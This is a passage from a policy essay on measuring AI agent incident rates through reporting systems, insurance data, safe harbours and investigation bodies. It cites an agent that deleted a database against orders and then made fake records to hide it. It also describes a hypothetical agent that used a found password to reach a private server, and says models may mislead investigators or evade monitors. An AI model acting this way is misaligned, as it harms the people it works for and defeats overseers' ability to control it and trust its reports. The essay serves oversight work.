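Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export control law allow companies to share, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former American competition officials see little need for a special exemption from competition law. It cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

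That statement covered technical details such as the signature of an attack, but did not give the same assurance about prices, output or customers. The number of tasks a model runs is close to a measure of output, so competition law may make it easier for developers to share incident data than exposure data. Task counts could also show rivals how fast a product is growing, and developers can hide them much more easily than airlines can hide how often they fly.

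Developers also have trade secrets to protect. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that worries about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and gives the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. Its counterexample is European aviation, where EU law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details. Some AI data is less sensitive. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the rate at which a model makes up facts neither helps attackers nor identifies customers. A record of how an agent broke out of its test environment is more sensitive.

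Many developers also delete their logs quickly or keep none, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). This makes it hard to investigate failures that come to light later. But a company can still keep a count of conversations to use as the denominator of an incident rate, even if it deletes their contents.

Stock market listings could make some of this information public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI is not in its sample because it is privately owned, but the paper links it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public. Their filings would then describe the main risks to investors, though these descriptions would fall well short of incident rates.

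Without the companies' figures, outsiders have to improvise. Trout and colleagues built one index of AI incidents and another of usage, drawing on message rates, business spending and the amount of text that models processed. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and usage by about 350 percent, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by

$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{4.5}\right)^2 \approx 80\%$$

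over two years. If longer tasks account for much of the growth in usage, and the number of tasks only doubled each year, the number of incidents per task did not fall at all. Trout and colleagues themselves consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

### What makes AI hard to count

A developer willing to publish everything would still have to choose a unit for measuring incident rates, such as uses or tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Suppose a model handles a million chats and 10,000 agent tasks, with 10 incidents in each group. The agent tasks have 100 times as many incidents per use. But if each chat uses 1,000 tokens and each agent task uses a million, the agent tasks have only a tenth as many incidents per token.

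The chemical industry has a similar difficulty, and most of the other technical obstacles are also familiar from elsewhere.

| Obstacle | In cybersecurity? | In early aviation? | What differs for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No natural unit of exposure | Yes, for breaches | No, flights and hours work well | Tasks range from one question to days of work |
| Open-ended failures | Yes, outside the list of known flaws | Less so | One model can do thousands of different jobs |
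| Person or machine at fault? | Often | Yes | Some agents act with almost no supervision |
| Adversaries who adapt | Yes | Rarely | Attackers can manipulate a model in plain language |
| One fault in many places | Yes | Yes, within an aircraft type | Three companies' models account for over 80 percent of deployments |
| Systems change quickly | Yes | Less so | Abilities change as well as flaws |
| The system hides its own failures | Attackers hide theirs | No | Largely new |

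EPSS shows that analysts can get around several of these obstacles by asking a narrow question, such as whether attackers will target one catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. An AI equivalent might estimate how often one version of a coding agent deletes files without permission, but it would not estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Disputes over whether a person or a model caused the harm also matter less for counting incidents than for lawsuits. In an example from National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, an AI tool adds a false note to a patient's record, the doctor misses it, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. A court has to decide who is liable, but a database can record both failures, as air accident investigators do when a crew misreads a badly designed instrument.

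Concealment is harder to deal with. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite orders to make no changes, then created about 4,000 fake records to cover this up. Many failures involve no deception, but an agent can still appear to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers. Engineers could identify and teach the reason a gauge misled operators at Three Mile Island, but the way a model hides failures may change with its next version or when the developer changes how it monitors the model.

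### Insurers as buyers of numbers

Another obstacle is that no regulator or large customer now insists on an incident rate from AI developers. McGregor thinks governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than reports of harm, because records of harm could increase powerful companies' liabilities. Insurers have a more direct interest in the rate because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

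For now, insurers mostly cover AI without pricing it. Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Insurers are beginning to close this gap by removing cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage and several other harms under a company's general liability policy. The insurer Berkley goes further and excludes any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters and would benefit if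 they worried more about AI.

Some insurers sell policies for AI errors. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover, but the largest developers want billions. The head of one AI insurer told the Wall Street Journal that cover on that scale doesn't exist. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that exclude AI risks from their policies.

Silent cover also makes claims involving AI hard to identify. If the misdiagnosed patient's family sues, the insurer may file the case as ordinary malpractice, with no sign that AI was involved. Trout and colleagues add that many lawsuits end in private settlements or take years to resolve, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. Insurers have also been reluctant to share data, because a company with better data can set better prices. Major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership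 until 2021.

After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began to analyse claims together and use what they learned to make practice safer. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to this work. But lawsuits helped to create the records it needed, whereas McGregor describes them as having the opposite effect on AI companies.

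### Can cover come before data?

In nuclear power, insurance helped to produce safety information that did not exist when insurers first sold cover. Utilities would not build reactors until insurance limited their losses, which the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made possible. Operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, insurers pooled the risk, and the government provided further cover if damages exceeded the pool. The insurers helped to produce the safety information by sending their own engineers to inspect plants.

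Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s these insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and that this later proved to be the right order of magnitude, unlike the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one per 20,000. How accurate the insurers were depends on the period and on what counts as serious. By 1979, American reactors had had one core melt in at most 500 reactor-years, which fits the insurers' figure well, but the rate to date is one in roughly 5,000, less than a tenth of what they estimated.

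For the insurers, overestimating the risk was safer than underestimating it. If every serious incident used up a $50 million policy, the expected yearly cost would be $125,000 at a rate of 1 in 400 and only $2,500 at 1 in 20,000. An insurer that charged for the higher rate would make a large profit if the lower one was right, but an insurer that charged for the lower rate might fail if the higher one was right.

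AI insurers often price policies by testing a model on simulated tasks and measuring its errors. This can work for common mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but it is much less useful for a fault that affects thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. The chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 1 in 500 if the claims are independent, but if a single fault in one popular model would trigger them all, there is a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion.

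Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by upstream model providers for now, because insurers can't yet cover these losses. This would protect the insurers, but their claims data would leave out many of the shared failures that matter most. Trout and colleagues still think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Trout works for a company that hopes to build this market, so the forecast may be optimistic. Even on this forecast, private insurers would cover almost none of the losses from a disaster costing more than $50 billion.

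### Is the field simply too young?

| American industry | Starting point | Body or data collection | Years between | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Ford Model T, 1908 | Current record of fatal crashes, 1975 | 67 | Decades of heavy death tolls |
| Aviation | First powered flight, 1903 | Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 | 73 | Crash of TWA 514 |
| Nuclear power | First full-scale power plant, 1957 | INPO and the precursor programme, 1979 | 22 | Three Mile Island |
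| Software flaws | First major internet worm, 1988 | CVE list, 1999; EPSS, 2019 | 11 and 31 | No single disaster |
| Frontier AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | No full equivalent | 4 so far | No comparable disaster yet |

By this measure it would be surprising if frontier AI already had such institutions. The starting points are debatable, and several industries had simpler forms of accident investigation or statistics earlier, but moving any date by ten years would not change the comparison much. In both aviation and nuclear power, the institutions also followed a disaster. American agencies published their voluntary practices for AI control incidents without such a disaster, only three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast by comparison.

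Development cycles may be a better measure than calendar years, however. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about 8 months to develop an AI agent, deploy it and learn from its use, compared with about 45 years for aircraft and 50 for nuclear plants. Frontier AI has therefore been through about six cycles since ChatGPT's release, while nuclear power had completed less than half of one by 1979. Developers have had plenty of chances to learn from failures, but faster development doesn't make legislatures, courts and new agencies work faster.

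Older industries don't necessarily have good numbers either. The chemical industry is much older than nuclear power, but its tanks and pipes are hard to count and it still has no full count of them. Companies have suffered computer break-ins for decades, but nobody can say reliably how likely a typical company is to have one, because the victims are hard to count. Self-driving cars, by contrast, had a mandatory reporting system while driverless taxis were still rare, because an existing road safety regulator had the power to demand reports.

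Older industries built trust and shared procedures over decades, often by learning from accidents. Mengesha objects that AI developers can't safely wait for that process. If an AI accident could be far worse and leave less time to respond, companies and governments would need to set up their arrangements before a major accident, although people usually become willing to fund them after one.

### What a law could change

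A legislature could fix most of the incentive problems. It could limit the use of incident reports in court, specify what information competitors may legally share, and require developers to keep logs and report the number of tasks each model runs. It could also make insurance compulsory, as legislatures have for nuclear reactors, so that someone has to price the risk. But limiting the use of reports in court might deprive people harmed by AI of evidence they need to win compensation, and developers can't comply with an insurance requirement if nobody sells the cover.

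A law could address some of the technical problems by imposing a workable convention. Regulators could define an agent task and make every developer count tasks the same way, much as the oil industry settled on hours worked as its unit. The unit would be imperfect, but a consistent count would at least show whether one kind of agent was becoming safer.

Laws cannot stop attackers from adapting or prevent a fault in a shared model from affecting many customers at once. They could require developers to look for concealed failures, but could not ensure that developers find them. A government could also slow the replacement of models so that more data accumulated on each, though a new model might still fail in ways that its predecessor could not. Keeping a model in use for eight months instead of four would double the expected number of incidents but narrow the uncertainty in the estimated incident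 rate by only about 30 percent.

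## What would have to be built, and who could run it?

A working system would let anyone look up how often a given kind of AI agent breaks its operator's limits, how uncertain that figure is, and what developers have done about it. Nobody has built one for frontier AI, but several proposals cover parts of it. GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses as well as incidents.
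2. Cover training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

None of the seven would require anyone to report how many runs went well, so they would produce better accounts of failures but no failure rates.

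According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a national database with mandatory reporting of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses would be voluntary. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports, and adds a channel for reports from the public, a shared system for classifying incidents and an independent agency to investigate major ones.

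Ortega would limit reporting to threats to national security but give the government more power. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose such a threat. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. Suppose the developer claims that its model can't help someone without cybersecurity training find and exploit a security flaw. If an untrained user did so with the model's help, that would be an incident even if nobody was harmed.

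This definition covers precursors and adapts to each model, but it is a poor basis for an incident rate, because a developer that made 50 specific claims would probably have more incidents than one that made five vague ones. Ortega's scheme also applies only after public release, so it would probably have missed most of the main incidents of 2026, which happened in training or testing.

The disagreement over how to report near misses affects which risk estimates are possible. Voluntary reports can't yield rates, as aviation found, but requiring companies to write up every near miss gives them a reason to interpret the term narrowly. One compromise would be to require only a count of near misses, which monitoring software can mostly produce, and to collect detailed accounts through a confidential channel.

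### Deciding what to report

The federal definitions of October 2026 are a good starting point, but companies could exploit the vague word "significant". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine industries and gives an example of companies exploiting a reporting rule. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole received 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

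A list of events that always count would leave less room for this. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives examples from the federal document, including agents that operate physical equipment in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. The list could add entering someone else's computer system, copying model weights and disabling a monitor. The general definition would still have to cover events that are not on the list.

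Deadlines could then depend on severity:

- For serious incidents, such as harm to a person or entry into an outside system, the developer sends a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 60 days.
- For other control incidents, it sends a standard report every month.
- For near misses, it sends a count every quarter, and staff can send details to the confidential channel.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might not produce useful information. The burden depends mainly on how many events the requirements cover. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. At those rates, a developer with 1,000 events would have 820 harmless ones, and writing them up at two hours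 each would take 1,640 hours, less than a year's work for one employee. With 100,000 events, the same work would take more than 80 employees a year, which is why the proposal above calls only for a count of near misses.

Duplicate requirements would add to the cost. According to Wei and Heim, 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents. AI developers already face different reporting rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. A single form and address would reduce the duplication. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works this way, taking one report of a chemical spill or a rail accident and passing it to the agencies concerned.

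Companies that sell services built on AI models should also have to forward their customers' reports, because a public hotline alone would miss most complaints. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer, and only 10 percent told a government agency.

### What a useful report would contain

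The following report is hypothetical. Its fields are based partly on *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which recommends reporting the exact version of the system and details of the tools it used.

| Field | Entry (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Dates | Agent acted on 3 March; monitor raised an alert on 4 March; developer sent first notice on 6 March |
| Category | Serious control incident: entry into an outside system |
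| System | Exact versions of the model and of the software that runs it as an agent |
| Task | Repairing software in a pre-release test |
| Permissions | Running code; reaching approved websites through a gateway |
| Event | A download failed. The agent found a password in a public file and used it to get the same software from a company's private server |
| Barriers | The gateway let the connection through; the monitor caught it 19 hours later |
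| Cause | The list of approved sites included a whole hosting service instead of one address |
| Exposure | 12,000 runs in this category in March, with one control incident |
| People affected | Developer told the server's owner on 5 March; no known damage |
| Evidence | Developer is keeping the logs, model and test environment for two years |
| Response | Developer narrowed the list, then recreated the failed download 2,000 times. The agent had reached the server in 60 of 2,000 trials before the change and reached it in none afterwards |

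The last entry shows why investigators need to be able to recreate the event. If the developer had only repeated the ordinary task 2,000 times, it would have learned little about whether the change worked. At a rate of 1 incident per 12,000 runs, there was an 85 percent chance of seeing no incidents even if the change had done nothing.

Developers also have to keep the evidence until someone looks for it. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its rules. Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a 30-day limit on test logs would have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it. Test logs contain little customer data, so developers could keep them for two years with little loss of privacy. For customers' logs, *Incident Analysis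 for AI Agents* recommends longer storage when an agent has riskier tools or tasks, such as making purchases from a user's account. Developers could still count runs and alerts for customers whose agreements prevent them from storing any data.

Full reports would also help attackers. In the hypothetical case, publishing the password's location before the company changed the password would invite others to use it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure. With this approach, the public version could explain that the list of approved sites was too broad but omit the server's name. The body that runs the reporting system should decide what to withhold, because a developer might classify a merely embarrassing fact as dangerous. That body could also set a time limit, such as 180 days, after which the withheld details become public unless someone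 shows that they are still dangerous.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. To shorten such delays, developers could route all internet traffic from their test agents through a gateway that records each connection's time and destination. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that federal guidance already recommends a monitored gateway. A victim could then send the time and network address of an attack to a shared contact desk, and each developer could search its records for a match.

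Developers could also make agents attach an identifier to each message, but an agent that had escaped its limits might remove it. Records kept at the gateway are safer if the agent can't alter them, but they wouldn't cover an agent that found another way onto the internet. If an agent attacked from a hijacked computer, the victim could trace the attack only to that computer's owner, and investigators would have to trace the connection back one step at a time, as they do with human hackers.

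### From reports to a published rate

Before anyone can publish a rate, developers have to agree on what counts as a run. One task can launch many agents, as OpenAI's test did. If each of the 1,200 agents counted as a run, that test would add 1,200 runs and perhaps 700 incidents to the statistics. A more useful definition would treat a task and all its agents as one run. Developers could separately record the number of agents and the hours they worked, since a task with 1,200 agents has more ways to go wrong.

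One line of an annual table might look like this. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Task and permissions | Developers | Runs | Control incidents | Near misses | Rate per million runs (95% interval) | Planted incidents detected | Corrected rate per million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair in pre-release tests; can run code and reach approved websites | 4 | 600,000 | 30 | 240 | 50 (34 to 70) | 40 of 50 | 63 (43 to 92) |

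The last two columns adjust for incidents that the monitors missed. Auditors would stage 50 incidents without warning the monitoring staff and count how many the staff noticed. If the staff noticed 40, or 80 percent, dividing the observed rate of 50 by 0.8 would give about 63. The wider interval allows for uncertainty in both the observed rate and the detection percentage. The federal guidance already tells companies to test their monitors with simulated attacks, so auditors could build on those tests.

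This correction would also make comparisons between developers fairer. It is accurate only if real incidents are as easy to detect as staged ones. They may be harder to detect when an agent hides what it does, so even the corrected rate could be too low.

Developers may not want competitors to see how many tasks they run. The statisticians could publish only the total for all four. But if only two developers contributed to a line, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With three, two would have to share their figures to find the third's. The statisticians could leave out lines with fewer than three contributors or combine them with similar ones, although combining them would mix tasks with different risks.

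A table like this can look more precise than it is. Workshop participants warned that detailed risk models could create a false sense of accuracy when the evidence is weak. The table should therefore show what developers measured, with its range, and not combine it with expert guesses about catastrophe. Analysts who want to estimate the chance of a disaster should publish that estimate separately, as a range spanning powers of ten if necessary.

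### Safe harbour for reports, but not for negligence

Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Physicians may not act as they say they would, but fear of legal consequences comes up in many industries. For AI, GovAI recommends trying safe harbours on a small scale first.

A safe harbour could stop regulators and people suing the developer from using its incident report, while leaving them free to use the original logs. If an agent damaged a company's files, the company could still demand the logs and seek compensation, but it could not use the developer's frank explanation of its mistake in the report. This is close to aviation's use immunity. The law would also have to require the developer to keep the logs.

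Such a promise could shield negligence, so it should not cover false reports, deliberate concealment or a failure to fix a known fault. A developer that mistakenly connected a test to the live internet and reported it promptly would be protected, but it would not be protected for a repeat six months later if it had ignored the cause. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, similarly suggests combining safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

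Thierer worries that a national database could lead to more lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that taking part would reduce that risk, because a company could show that it had learned from incidents and acted reasonably. Both could be right, since the same record would help a company that had fixed the fault and hurt one that hadn't. That would give companies a sensible incentive to fix faults, as long as they can't avoid it by staying out of the database.

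Employees who report incidents need protection too. Removing a name from a report may not hide who sent it if only six people at the developer know about the test. The confidential channel could wait and combine similar cases before publishing a lesson, and the law could forbid companies from punishing them for reporting.

### Investigating, and making someone respond

A developer's own report may miss causes that reflect badly on its managers. For serious cases, outside investigators would need logs, interviews and access to the version of the model involved in the incident, running in the same environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests doing the most sensitive work at the developer's offices or through a secure connection, so that the model never leaves the company's control. The federal guidance recommends preserving as much of the model and its environment as an investigation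 needs.

Workshop participants thought an organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, which would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. But few organisations have the necessary skills, and a strict rule against past business ties could leave almost none eligible. A public investigation board with its own engineers would depend less on these few organisations.

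Investigators also can't rely on the model's own account of why it acted. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding behaviour that succeeds) have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that no method reliably minimises this problem. A model's written reasoning is still worth reading, but records from the gateway and other outside tools are better evidence of what it did.

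The proposals give investigators different powers. Dixon and Frase's agency would make recommendations, much as the NTSB does. Ortega's could order all relevant developers to change their security and safety procedures. An order is harder to ignore, but if investigators misunderstood the cause, it could impose the same bad fix on every company. A middle course would require each developer to answer a recommendation within 60 days, either by describing its fix or by explaining why it won't make one. The board would publish the answers, and a regulator could order changes when the danger was urgent or the explanation was poor.

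### Who could run it

| Host | Access to data | Independence | Trust among reporters | Funding | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand data if the law allows | Separate from companies, but open to political pressure and capture | Low if it can punish them | Taxes or fees | Inspections, fines, orders |
| Neutral body, like NASA in aviation | Mostly what people choose to send | High if its budget is secure | Potentially high | Taxes | Little or none |
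| Industry body, like INPO | Deep access to members | Low | High among members, lower among the public | Members' fees | Peer pressure |
| Information-sharing centre | Warnings and technical details from members | Depends on who controls it | Fairly high among members | Fees or grants | None |
| Investigation board | Deep access, but only to selected cases | High if the law protects it | Mixed, because its findings can embarrass | Taxes | Can demand evidence but only recommend changes |
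| Insurers' pool | Claims and policyholders' data | Has a financial interest in the result | Limited by fear of higher premiums | Premiums | Can set conditions or refuse cover |

Voluntary reporting will always leave gaps, so some reports would have to be mandatory, and a regulator is the obvious body to collect them. But Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look ineffective. Wei and Heim also find that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because people are less candid with an organisation that can fine them.

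NASA's success in running aviation's confidential reporting system makes a neutral body attractive, and the workshop participants wanted one that belonged to neither government nor industry. But neutrality isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and had NASA run it, yet only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The count doesn't show what share of rail traffic those 23 companies carried. The aviation system's designers had consulted the industry early, and labour unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. AI companies have almost no unions, so whoever runs a confidential channel for them would have to build trust another way.

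An industry body could start sooner because developers already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that details of how developers implement and use their sharing agreement are unclear. INPO works partly because a separate regulator inspects the same nuclear plants. Without such a check, AI developers that pay for an industry body could pressure it to choose definitions that make them look good or to publish less.

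An information-sharing centre is good at sending urgent warnings but has little reason to count uneventful runs. An insurers' pool has a direct interest in exposure and could collect data on it, much as US insurers that cover terrorism supply data each year. But the pool would learn little about failures inside a developer that has no suitable policy, or about harms that don't lead to a claim.

The strongest arrangement would probably divide the work among three bodies. A regulator would collect mandatory reports and exposure figures, a neutral body would run the confidential channel and publish the statistics, and a separate board would investigate the few most serious cases. They would need shared ID numbers for incidents so that the statisticians could remove duplicates without revealing who had sent a confidential report. In the United States, NIST could do some of the neutral body's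 work because it isn't a regulator. In its October guidance, however, NIST asks companies to share incidents with the National Security Agency too, which might make some foreign companies and employees reluctant to report.

The cost would be modest. The Chemical Safety Board spends about $14 million a year and has fewer than 50 employees, which works out to at least $280,000 per employee. At that rate, a statistics unit of 40 people would cost about $11 million a year, though AI engineers may demand higher salaries. If five large developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $2.2 million, less than half a percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under California's law. A full regulator would cost much more. In fiscal year 2024, the NTSB received about $140 million, and the NRC's budget was more than $900 million, most of it from fees on the companies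 it regulates.

Fees set by law would protect the unit from the yearly budget fights that threaten the Chemical Safety Board. They could also make it dependent on the companies it studies. Charging every developer by a fixed formula, and giving none of them the power to withhold payment, would reduce that danger.

### Models with no developer watching

All of this works best when a developer runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and alter it on their own computers without the developer knowing. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang describe this as more worrying than the Hugging Face breach.

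Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports along the whole supply chain. A cloud company might notice a rented server attacking other machines, a maker of agent software might receive crash reports, and a victim might recover the malicious code. A regulator could require the two companies to report, while the victim would need an easy way to report voluntarily. Matias and Zhang also object to rules that apply only to models trained with a certain amount of computing power, because an agent's danger depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that governments be able to replace measures like computing power, not just adjust the thresholds.

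Better reporting would still not supply a full denominator. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure, because one copy might sit unused while another runs a million tasks. Cloud companies could count the runs they host if customers let them see enough, but nobody can count runs on private computers. The annual table could therefore give rates for some hosted open-weight models and only minimum counts for the rest. If criminals avoided the monitored services, those services would have low rates even if AI crime rose elsewhere.

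### What could start now

Without any new law, developers could adopt a common reporting form, keep test logs for longer, count runs and set up a shared contact desk. They could also report to NIST the incidents and near misses that NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes, although the first results would come only from willing companies. Three or four developers could still test whether they classify the same ten events the same way, which could expose a bad definition before a legislature wrote it into law.

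The White House task force has called incident reporting a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Emil Michael is working on the reporting process and could, with little effort, add the number of comparable runs and what monitoring was in place.

Compulsory exposure figures, the power to demand evidence, and protection from lawsuits would need legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains incident reporting, independent audits and emergency powers, and would override state law on three specific functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. A single national definition would make the data easier to combine, but if Congress overrode state rules and set a higher reporting threshold, there could be less information than before. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing regulators may already have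 authority to deal with harms that a reporting system uncovers, so some responses may not need new powers.

An agent can cross borders in seconds, as the Australian Medicare case showed, so governments would also need to agree on how to exchange confidential reports and trace agents. According to Wei and Heim, a country generally has to set up its own national reporting system before it can join the International Atomic Energy Agency's system. Governments could follow the same order for AI, starting with a few whose national reporting systems are compatible, although open-weight models would still reach people in countries that had not joined.
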